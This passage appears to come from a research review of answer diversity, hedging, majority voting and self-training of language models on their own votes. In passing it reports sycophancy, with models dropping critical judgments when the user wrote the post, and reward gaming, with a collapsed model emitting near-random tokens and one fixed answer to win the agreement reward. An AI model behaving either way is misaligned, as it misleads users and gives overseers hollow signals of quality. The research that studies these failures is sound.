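The paper proposes asking the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer. On a scale where 100 means the answers have nothing in common, this raised variety from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. But asking for a list of jokes without probabilities reached 58.8, and *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that requesting probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or slightly worse. With either method, the trained model can still produce the less common answers. Repeated samples from an ordinary prompt show how a model usually replies, but they can miss much of what it can produce.

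### Similar answers within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known recent measurement. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the similarity over all pairs of answers that one model gave to one request. For the 25 models the paper describes in detail, this average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

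Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models gave identical mottos.

The comparison with unrelated requests makes the effect look larger than it is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, observed that any two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a style, which raises their similarity even if the ideas differ. They took answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. Pairs in the original study passed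 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real but much smaller than it first appears.

If two different ideas already score 0.7 on embedding similarity, a reward based on that score has only a narrow range in which to distinguish agreement from a shared topic.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute that one idea dominates. The river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers to the request for a metaphor about time, and in 80.5% of 750 answers they collected from 15 other models. Nobody has measured how often people would choose it. Writers have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The river is also a concrete image, and in that respect it is more like the repeated city than "it is hard to say".

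### Which stage of training narrows the answers

Comparing finished models can't show which part of their training made them alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separates the stages by using Olmo 3, whose developers published the model as it stood after each one. Its two main versions are Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

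| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimization | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Most of Think's loss of variety came from fine-tuning, before any preference training, probably because it was trained on reasoning examples written by only two other models. Instruct was trained on a wider range of sources, kept more variety at first and then lost more of it to preference training. When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it kept 93% of its variety. These results come from one family of fairly small models, but they show that a narrow set of answers is not in itself a sign of RLHF.

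The loss of variety in meaning could also hide disagreement. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety, yet on balance its answers still contradicted one another. A test based on embeddings might count two answers as the same even if a test for contradiction would count them as different.

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on a set of programming tasks, and 83% remained on a test of following formatting instructions. Shypula and colleagues counted variety only among outputs of acceptable quality, and found that preference-trained models had more of it than base or fine-tuned ones. The preference-trained models wrote usable programs that were more alike, but they wrote so many more of them that the total variety rose. For a question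 with one right answer, such as the year a bridge opened, losing the other answers is an improvement, as long as the model keeps the right one.

### Raters have rewarded both evasion and confidence

Raters' attitudes to uncertainty bear more directly on hedging, and here the evidence points in two directions.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic had earlier trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

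Yet raters also tend to mark down answers that express uncertainty, as *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found in the preference data that developers use for this kind of training. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias in reward models, which gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whether or not the answers were good.

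The two findings are compatible because they concern different requests. Raters may well prefer a reply that avoids the subject when a request is dangerous, but they may prefer one that sounds sure when a question is factual and they don't check the facts. A single model can therefore learn to be evasive on sensitive subjects and overconfident on factual questions.

### Factual questions get too few hedges

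Sadi and colleagues collected models' answers to factual questions in May 2026. Their five open-weight models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, so a hedge gives some warning of an error. But a reader who relied on hedges to spot errors would still miss about three quarters of them.

They summarise this with a measure called AUROC. Pick one wrong answer and one right answer at random, and ask which sounds less certain. The AUROC is the probability that it is the wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 would mean that wording separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 is what a coin toss would achieve. The models scored 0.56. The two hedging rates alone give nearly the same result:

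$$0.5 + \frac{0.247 - 0.111}{2} \approx 0.57$$

Few of the wrong answers without a hedge were emphatic. Sadi and colleagues sorted answers into three levels, and the middle one included plain statements along with words such as "likely" and "generally". Of the wrong answers, 73.2% fell into this middle level and only 2.1% were assertive ("definitely"). The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging. The share of wrong answers without a hedge differed considerably between models, at 60.8% for Gemma 4 and 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super.

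The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each model took its most probable token at every step, which usually gives something close to the mode answer. The figures imply that about 14% of answers contained a hedge when the question included all the necessary information. So the mode answer to a short factual question is usually a plain claim, and an agreement reward would start by reinforcing that.

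### Opinions and personal conduct get many more

The same five models behaved differently when Sadi and colleagues asked for opinions. Raters judged 67.8% of the answers to clearly worded opinion questions balanced. A balanced answer may be the right one to a contested question, but this result also means that a noncommittal reply is often the starting model's most likely answer.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of actual evasion. The study used 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each of seven models first commented on a post as an account of somebody else's conduct, then replied to the same post as if the user had written it. Depending on the model, between 27.7% and 46.3% of the critical judgments in the comments disappeared from the replies, although the models were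 evidently able to judge the conduct. Movement the other way was rare, at 4.0% for Llama and none for Claude.

The comparison is a little weaker because only the first prompt asked for an evaluation. The second contained just the post, so a model might have withheld its judgment partly because nobody had explicitly asked for it.

On a second forum, for unpopular opinions, every model's most common reply was to agree with part of the post and criticise another part. These replies made up between 55.6% (GPT-4o) and 77.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of each model's responses. Some may be specific, because a long post can contain both good and bad arguments. But "you have a point, although there are other considerations" would fit nearly any post, and a lenient same-meaning test could group many such replies together.

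Models hedge much less when they have a settled norm to rely on. Javed, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, asked seven models whether people from 205 national and ethnic groups should have human rights such as a fair hearing. They counted a reply as a hedge if it brought in an opposing view without firmly rejecting it. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged at least once for 2.4% of the groups and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 28.6%.

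Despite the seemingly high second figure, Gemini hedged in only between 1% and 8% of all its replies, since each group appeared in 23 questions and no group drew hedging in more than six of them. Its hedges usually came with an answer, and it failed to affirm a right for only 2.4% of the groups. No model hedged on slavery or torture, while the right to take part in elections drew the most hedging on average. Adding "given their history" to the question increased hedging in every model.

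### Refusals without hedging

Refusing is separate from hedging, because a refusal can be completely firm. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. The models declined 77% of the time; 90% of those refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge. Apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, but in at most 4% by early 2026.

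The requests were harmful, so these refusals were mostly appropriate and provide little evidence of how often models refuse needlessly. They do show that counting hedging words would not detect a model that had become evasive by refusing more.

The wording of refusals also affects agreement. Some of the older models, including GPT-4o, gave much the same short refusal every time, without a reason. Stock refusals match across samples and different questions, even under an exact-match test. If a model already refuses a harmless but sensitive question in most of its samples, an agreement reward will push it towards refusing every time.

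### When the mode answer is a hedge

Whether a hedge is the mode answer depends on how often the model hedges and on how its specific answers are spread. Suppose it gives one particular hedge with probability $h$, and when it does commit itself, its favourite answer makes up a share $s$ of its specific answers. The favourite then has probability $(1-h)s$, and the hedge is more common when

$$h > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

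If the model names the same year in 95% of its specific answers ($s = 0.95$), the hedge needs a probability of about 0.49 to be more likely than that year. If the specific answers are scattered and the favourite has a share of 0.4, the hedge needs only about 0.29. The same vote splitting gave "the late 1860s" its narrow lead.

When the model clearly favours one answer to a short factual question, its most common response is therefore likely to be a confident claim, especially if its raters disliked expressions of doubt. That claim may well be wrong. Many hedged replies also name an answer, and a program that extracts only the year will count "I think it was 1932" as a vote for 1932. Agreement training on questions like these should mostly make the model more uniform and more confident.

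A hedge is more likely to be the model's most common answer when the user wants a verdict on their own conduct or on a contested opinion, or when the subject is sensitive enough that raters rewarded caution. It is harder to predict whether a hedge will be most common for questions about obscure facts. The model's specific answers vary from sample to sample, which makes it easier for a hedge to be the most common, but raters may have taught the model to guess anyway.

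The same agreement reward could make one model more evasive and another more overconfident, or do both to a single model on different subjects. To predict which will happen, a developer can sample the starting model several times on the intended training prompts and see which reply is most common. These samples also provide a baseline for later tests of evasiveness, because without them the developer can't tell whether the agreement reward created a hedge or whether it was already there from preference training.

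## Selecting the answer that most samples share

Choosing among a model's samples doesn't change its answer probabilities, so selection alone can't teach the model to hedge. The selection rule can still favour vaguer replies that the model already gives, depending mostly on whether the task calls for a short answer or free text.

### Voting on short answers

Self-consistency, the method of Wang and colleagues, starts with a prompt that contains between four and eight worked examples, each ending with "The answer is" and the result. The model writes 40 solutions to a new question, at a temperature high enough to make them differ. A program reads off what follows "The answer is" in each solution, ignores the reasoning, and returns the most frequent of the $m$ answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$:

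$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

In 2022, selecting the most common answer among samples raised the accuracy of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school word problems. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution gave about the same accuracy (74.1%), because those probabilities were similar for right and wrong solutions.

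Those gains have largely disappeared because recent models make far fewer mistakes on such problems. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on 500 competition problems, with a second model picking the most consistent answer. Using fifteen samples instead of one raised accuracy from 98% to 99.6%, a gain of at most eight questions for fifteen times the compute. A smaller Gemini model gained 0.4 points on questions that require combining several documents.

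However, raw gains somewhat understate the benefit of voting, because a model that is already right 98% of the time can gain only two points. The share of errors that voting eliminates is a better measure. It was 41% for PaLM and 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the Gemini figure is based on very few questions. Althoubi used this measure to compare reasoning models with others. On the same competition problems, going from one sample to eight eliminated about a quarter of the errors for both groups. On four other benchmarks, it eliminated 16% for the reasoning models and 9% for the rest.

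Voting helps when the correct answer is the most common one but doesn't appear every time. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and one wrong answer has 0.5, a single sample is right 30% of the time, but a large vote is almost never right. This explains how voting in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* could hurt on most questions yet slightly raise average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. Voting raised accuracy on a few questions by as much as 66 or 70 points, which outweighed many smaller losses.

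### Why voting cannot create a hedge here

Taking more samples can't make a rare hedge win the vote, because it only estimates the model's existing probabilities more precisely. A hedge that is already the model's most common reply could win, but only if the program that counts the votes treated it as an answer.

The program that counts the votes usually ignores a sample that gives no answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, the program dropped any sample without an extractable answer before the vote. That affected only about one sample in a hundred, but the same rule could do more harm on a question where the model often declines. If twelve samples out of twenty say "it is hard to say", five say 1931 and three say 1932, the program discards the twelve and returns "1931" without a hedge. Voting on short answers is therefore more likely to remove a justified hedge than to add a needless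 one.

Reporting the vote share could restore some of the lost information. For example, "1931, from five samples out of twenty" would show the user how weak the support was.

### Choosing among paragraphs

Counting fails in free text, where twenty summaries of the same document will probably be twenty different strings with one vote each. Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces the count with a similarity score. The model writes $N$ replies, a program scores the similarity $U$ of every pair, and the reply with the highest average similarity wins:

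$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y' \in Y} U(y, y')$$

If $U$ is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, this is a majority vote, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed that several other recent methods are also special cases. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the selected answer as the most central point among the samples.

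The reply most similar to the others can be a vaguer one. Suppose a model writes "It opened in March 1932", "It opened in May 1932" and "It opened in 1932". If similarity is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both replies, the two replies with a month score 0.8 against each other and 0.89 against the one with only the year. They each average 0.84, so the year-only reply wins with an average of 0.89. That seems like the right choice, as the model is evidently unsure of the month. If there had been a fourth reply, also "It opened in March 1932", that answer would have won by 0.90 to 0.89.

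An evasive reply scores badly under the same rule. "It is hard to say" shares only the word "it" with the other answers and would average 0.21. It would do well only under a lenient score such as the no-contradiction test, where it would tie for first with the answer that gives only the year.

Few studies have measured what these methods pick. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) cites earlier work in which the chosen outputs were close in length to texts written by people. The paper's own variant, which also weights each reply by the model's probability for it, tends to pick short outputs, because a longer text usually has a lower probability. Dividing by length is meant to correct this. Length is only a rough guide to specificity, because a specific answer such as "1932" is shorter than most evasive ones.

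Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, dropped the similarity formula. Their method puts all the replies, usually eight, into one prompt and asks the model to choose the most consistent one. On word problems, where ordinary voting also works, the two methods did about equally well (90.2% and 90.4%). On one question that asked for a list of names, no two replies matched, and the model picked the list whose names appeared most often in the others.

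They also measured informativeness on 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A fine-tuned model judged whether each reply was truthful and whether it was informative.

| Model and method | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, one ordinary answer | 62.1% | 95.1% |
| PaLM 2-L, most consistent of eight | 67.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, one ordinary answer | 79.8% | 99.7% |
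| GPT-3.5 Turbo, most consistent of eight | 82.5% | 99.6% |

Informativeness rose for one model and barely changed for the other, whereas it should have fallen if consistency favoured evasive replies. But the judge only marked each reply as informative or not, and nearly every reply passed, so a shift from "March 1932" to "1932" would probably not have affected the score.

The results on summaries are less reassuring. When Chen and colleagues asked the model to choose the most detailed summary instead of the most consistent, overlap with the human-written summary rose from 40.2 to 42.4 on government reports and from 31.7 to 33.0 on television transcripts. The most consistent summary therefore wasn't always the most detailed, and it sometimes left out useful content. Selecting for consistency still improved on a single ordinary summary, which scored 38.8 and 30.6.

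Some methods build a new reply from the samples instead of choosing one. *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross* (2024) merges the segments that several samples share. Such a merge is likely to drop a detail that appears in only one sample, whether it is made up or true.

### Making answers coarser on purpose

In work on multi-granularity answers, the loss of detail is deliberate. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona and colleagues built a set of 12,452 factual questions with correct answers ordered from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the list runs from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. Their decoding method samples several replies, then asks a model to state what the replies have in common, or to output "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

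The headline gain of nearly 20 points is the difference between two scores for the same aggregated answers, one marked against the most specific correct answer and the other against the whole list. The comparison with ordinary decoding at temperature 0 is more useful. The table gives approximate results for PaLM 2-M. The top row was calculated by subtraction, assuming that ordinary decoding never produced "I don't know".

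| Outcome | Ordinary decoding | Aggregated answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and most specific | 45% | 36–38% |
| Correct but coarser | 5% | 20% |
| "I don't know" | 0% | 7% |
| Wrong | 50% | 35–37% |

Aggregation turned many wrong answers into correct but less specific ones, but it also lost some answers that had been both specific and correct. Telling the model that it could say "I don't know" reduced errors by about as much, but the model then abstained on about 20% of questions.

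Whether the answers became less informative depends on how much a coarse answer is worth. Yona and colleagues score the most specific correct answer 1, the next level $e^{-\lambda}$, the level after that $e^{-2\lambda}$, and a wrong answer or an abstention 0. Average informativeness rose on this scale because errors count as uninformative, but the table shows how much this depends on $\lambda$. The model lost about 8 specific correct answers per hundred and gained 15 coarse ones, so the average rises only if a coarse answer is worth more than roughly half a specific one. For someone who needs the town, "England" is worth much less than that. Coarse answers are also easier to guess, as the paper acknowledges, since a Russian-sounding name is enough to suggest "Russia".

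Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, let developers control how coarse an answer is. They sampled 100 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and started from the largest group. They then added nearby groups one step at a time and had a model write a claim that covered all the groups included so far. If most samples date Brexit to 2020, for example, the method adds 2019 before 2016. They used a set of questions with known answers to determine how many samples the claim must cover to reach a chosen accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily as the claims widened.

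They also fine-tuned models to do this rewriting directly, which can go wrong. In one example, the original claim was that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994. At a moderate confidence level, the model sensibly wrote that he was born in 1994. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which tells the reader almost nothing.

To detect such losses, developers need a measure of specificity. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, count how many things of the same type a claim could describe. If $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of people in a database and $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ the number who fit claim $c$, the information in the claim is

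$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log |\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log |\mathcal{E}|}$$

Of about 12.35 million people in the database Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, "born in England" 0.28 and "is a person" zero.

Goren and colleagues used this measure to retest the aggregation method of Yona and colleagues on long answers such as biographies, by merging five full responses into one. They compared it with their own method, which splits a single response into claims and replaces each doubtful claim with a vaguer version. When both methods kept the same amount of information, the share of unsupported claims was higher in the merged responses, by 16 percentage points on one benchmark and 26 on the other. Merging whole responses gives little control over which details are kept. Goren and colleagues' method relies on the model's stated confidence in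 each claim rather than on agreement between responses.

Making answers vaguer can also remove a lot of detail for little gain in reliability. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked each claim against evidence and then kept it, made it coarser or removed it. In a test on 140 long answers, cautious fixed thresholds left 99.6% of the remaining claims supported but retained only 59% of the original specificity. Thresholds tuned on separate examples retained 94% of the specificity, with 99.3% of claims supported.

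### Disagreement as a warning

Disagreement among samples can also tell a developer when the model should hedge, without affecting which answer it gives. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, groups the samples by meaning and computes how scattered they are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of samples in group $i$. If nineteen samples give 1932 and one gives 1931, $H$ is 0.20 (using natural logarithms). For a split of twelve to eight, $H$ is 0.67, and for the four years with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.28. A system can answer plainly when $H$ is below some threshold and hedge or abstain when it is above. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends this as a safety check in hospitals because it needs no retraining. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a small classifier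 to predict the entropy from the model's internal activations.

The method only detects errors that vary. Althoubi describes a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen samples per question and separated errors the model repeated every time from errors that changed. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on the changing errors and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on the repeated ones. Even a high vote share is weak evidence on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that when the samples agreed most, the winning answer was correct 52.5% of the time for one model and 28.6% for the other.

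A vote share shows which answers need a hedge only if developers haven't trained the model to raise it. Rewarding the model for a high share can increase the share while accuracy stays the same, as preference training can.

Yona and colleagues propose using their aggregation method as a training reward, so that models learn to match their level of detail to what they know. This could work, but it carries a risk that aggregating only once doesn't. The content that samples share is seldom more specific than the samples themselves. If training makes the samples less specific and the developer then computes a new target from them, the answers could lose detail with each round, with no way to regain it.

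### Voting across rewordings

The samples discussed so far all come from one prompt. A developer can also reword the question several times and vote across the versions, hoping that the quirks of each wording cancel out. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on models that control a simulated robot arm, which take a camera image and an instruction and output a movement. Because movements are numerical, the researchers could express mathematically how voting affects the error.

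Let $a^\star$ be the correct movement. The movement produced by wording $k$ is $a^\star + b_k + \varepsilon_k$, where $b_k$ is the systematic error that the wording causes and $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise that averages zero. If the noise terms are independent, the expected squared error of the average of $K$ movements is

$$\Big\| \frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k \Big\|^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_k\|^2$$

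With repeated samples of one wording, every $b_k$ is the same, so the first term stays constant while the second shrinks as $K$ grows. With different wordings, the first term depends on the average of their systematic errors. If the original wording has no systematic error and the noise term is 4, one sample has an expected squared error of 4, and the average of four samples has an expected squared error of 1. If three of the four samples instead come from rewordings that each miss by 3 in the same direction, the average systematic error is 2.25, which squares to about 5.1. The total is then about 6.1, so the average is worse than a single sample of the original wording.

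The robot experiments followed this pattern. The researchers chose the most central movement instead of the average, because averaging two good grasps may produce a collision. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA, the weakest of their models, based on 250 attempts at each setting.

| Instructions | How the movement was chosen | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Most probable | 85.6% |
| Original | Most central of four samples | 86.4% |
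| Original and three rewordings | Most central of four | 68.8% |
| One rewording | Most probable | 47.6% |
| One rewording | Most central of four samples | 58.0% |
| Three rewordings | Most central of three | 53.2% |

Sampling one rewording four times recovered about ten points by reducing noise, but the model still performed far worse than it did on the original instruction. Adding three rewordings to the original instruction lowered its performance by nearly 17 points.

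This is an extreme case, because OpenVLA's developers had fine-tuned it on ten instructions that were always worded the same way. Stronger robot models lost much less when Li and colleagues reworded their instructions, and a language model trained on many phrasings should be less sensitive still. One of the researchers judged that about a third of the rewordings changed the task, but the losses were similar on the rest. Further training on reworded instructions raised OpenVLA's success rate on them to 83.6%, while the same amount of training on the originals left it at 50.8%.

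Rewording can also make voting return a hedge that the model would rarely give to the original question. Suppose a model hedges 5% of the time when asked "When did the bridge open?" but 70% of the time when asked "Is it known when the bridge opened?" or something similar. Across the original question and three such rewordings, the average probability of a hedge is 54%, so a hedge will often win the vote. A developer can catch this before voting by comparing how often the model hedges on each wording.

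## Training on majority votes where answers are short

Most research on training models on their own majority votes uses math problems, because a program can extract a number from each solution and compare the numbers exactly.

### Turning the vote into a reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning. The model trains on the same questions that will later test it, but without seeing the answers. Each round goes as follows:

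1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label.
4. The program keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. GRPO uses these rewards to update the model.

The next round starts from the updated model, so the pseudo-label can change as the model does. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through one set of 30 competition problems.

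Self-consistency preference optimization, which Prasad and colleagues proposed in 2024, pairs a solution that reached a frequent answer with one that reached a rare answer, and trains the model to prefer the first. Suppose a model answers a question twenty times, giving "1932" twelve times, "1931" seven times and "1934" once. A pair might set "1932" against "1934", leaving out "1931". Test-time reinforcement learning instead gives both losing answers a reward of 0 and makes both less likely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues note in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) that earlier methods of training on votes usually stopped after one or a few rounds, which leaves less time for training to reinforce a mistaken majority answer.

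### Large gains in mathematics

The table shows how often a single answer was correct before and after Zuo and colleagues trained two of their models. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% → 40.2% | 4.6% → 10.0% |
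| AMC | 35.6% → 68.1% | 23.3% → 32.3% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% → 83.4% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.1% → 27.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Training on one benchmark also improved the Qwen model's results on the others, so it had not just memorised its own answers. But some of the improvement may be better formatting. When Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained another Qwen model with correct labels in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the share of its solutions with a readable final answer rose from 67% to 84% in eight steps. They also caution that Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The Llama gains are smaller but probably better evidence that the votes contain useful information.

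Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, made the broadest comparison, covering 42 pairs of model and benchmark with three runs of each. Majority-vote training raised accuracy by 20.4 points on average, and their own variant raised it by 21.7. The variant links two solutions only if they reach the same answer, and links them more strongly if their reasoning uses similar wording and if the model gave their tokens high probabilities. It then looks for the group of solutions with the strongest links to one another and uses that group's answer as the pseudo-label.

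A minority answer can therefore win, but not easily. If all the links within a group are equally strong, a group of $n$ solutions beats a larger group of $m$ only if its links are more than $(m-1)/(n-1)$ times as strong. Eight correct solutions against 24 that share a wrong answer would need links about 3.3 times as strong. Higher confidence in the correct solutions can supply much of that factor, but if the model is more confident in the wrong ones, the same rule favors the wrong answer. CoRE's advantage over the plain vote averaged only 1.3 points but reached 7.5 where the votes were contested.

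### How a model can outperform its own votes

In one run by Zuo and colleagues, a model trained on majority votes gave single answers that were over 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote, although one might expect such training to make the model only about as accurate as the vote.

They attribute this partly to what they call a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 113, and eight samples give 204 twice and six other wrong numbers once each. The pseudo-label is 204, which is wrong, so the two samples that gave it are wrongly rewarded. The other six get 0, as they would with the correct label. On AIME 2024, the pseudo-labels were right only 37% of the time at the start, but 92% of the rewards were right. The most frequent answers made up just 16.6% of the original model's answers, so most wrong answers did not match the wrong label.

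The 92% is only about five points better than the accuracy of giving every answer a reward of 0, which would teach the model nothing. The untrained model got about 13% of its answers right, so those rewards would be correct about 87% of the time. In the example above, the only answer that training makes more common is a wrong one. Lucky hits limit the damage from a bad label, but they can't explain how a model learns to solve a problem when its majority vote was wrong.

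### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards that come entirely from the model's own outputs, such as votes and confidence. They concluded that all such rewards "sharpen" the model, meaning they strengthen its existing preferences.

For majority votes, they derived the effect from the usual reinforcement learning objective with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. If $p$ is the probability of the majority answer, the best possible update multiplies it by $e^{1/\beta}$ and rescales:

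$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.4, the right answer with probability 0.3, and various other answers the rest of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and a full update in every round, the probabilities change like this:

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
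| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The formula doesn't include correctness, so swapping the labels on the two columns would not change any of the numbers. He et al. proved that the majority answer's probability tends to 1 as long as the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely. Real updates go only part of the way in each round, so the process takes longer.

The proof measures the KL penalty from the latest version of the model. A penalty measured from the original model would stop the wrong answer's probability at 0.64 in this example. But $\beta$ is usually much smaller than 1. Shafayat and colleagues set it to 0.001, which by this formula would hardly restrain the wrong answer.

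The experiments mostly fit the theory. He et al. trained a small Qwen model on about 17,000 problems, and at first training on majority votes worked as well as training on correct labels. Later the model's answers became more consistent but less accurate. Nearly every combination of settings they tried ended this way, and their most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps. They also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding confidence instead of agreement with the majority vote. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

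Whether training helps depends largely on whether the starting model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. A Llama base model collapsed within 40 steps, while more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout training for a Qwen model that had already learned from another model's worked solutions. He et al. suggest testing how long a model takes to collapse before starting expensive training with correct labels. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse tended to gain more from such training.

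The size of the training set also mattered. The model did not collapse within 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but it did with 512 or more. In an extreme test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which nearly all the initial votes were wrong. The model became certain of its wrong answers, yet it improved on other problems. They think it memorised a few isolated answers without changing much else. If so, small training sets are fairly safe for the model's general ability, but not for its answers to the training questions.

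### What a collapsed model writes

Shafayat and colleagues give the clearest description of a collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and 17,398 from a harder set called DAPO. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems and was rewarded for each solution whose answer matched the majority. For comparison, they ran the same training with correct labels, and they tested both versions on other competition problems.

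On the MATH and AIME problems, training on majority votes worked about as well as training on correct labels. On DAPO, accuracy rose at a similar rate until somewhere between 400 and 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct labels kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed on the MATH problems when training continued for more than two passes. When accuracy fell, the agreement reward suddenly jumped and the model's output probabilities moved far from those of the original model.

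After the collapse, the model wrote a string of nearly random tokens, followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The reply looks like a definite answer rather than a hedge or a refusal, but it gives the reader no information because it barely depends on the question. It also earns the maximum reward. Shafayat and colleagues suggest avoiding the collapse by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when.

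Rewards for confidence fail in other ways. When He and colleagues rewarded the model for the product of its token probabilities, its answers became very short, because every extra token lowers the product. Rewards based on average entropy made it fill its answers with repeated text. Majority voting avoided both problems because its reward depends only on the final answer, and training with it deteriorated more slowly.

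Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warn in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn rewards under majority voting by answering "0" to every problem. Their method, CoVo, therefore also scores the reasoning. After each step of a solution, it measures how likely the model would be to give each of the answers found in the samples. A solution scores well if the model favours that solution's final answer after most steps and settles on it early. They found that correct solutions tend to have this pattern. CoVo also gives a bonus for less predictable steps, which encourages variety.

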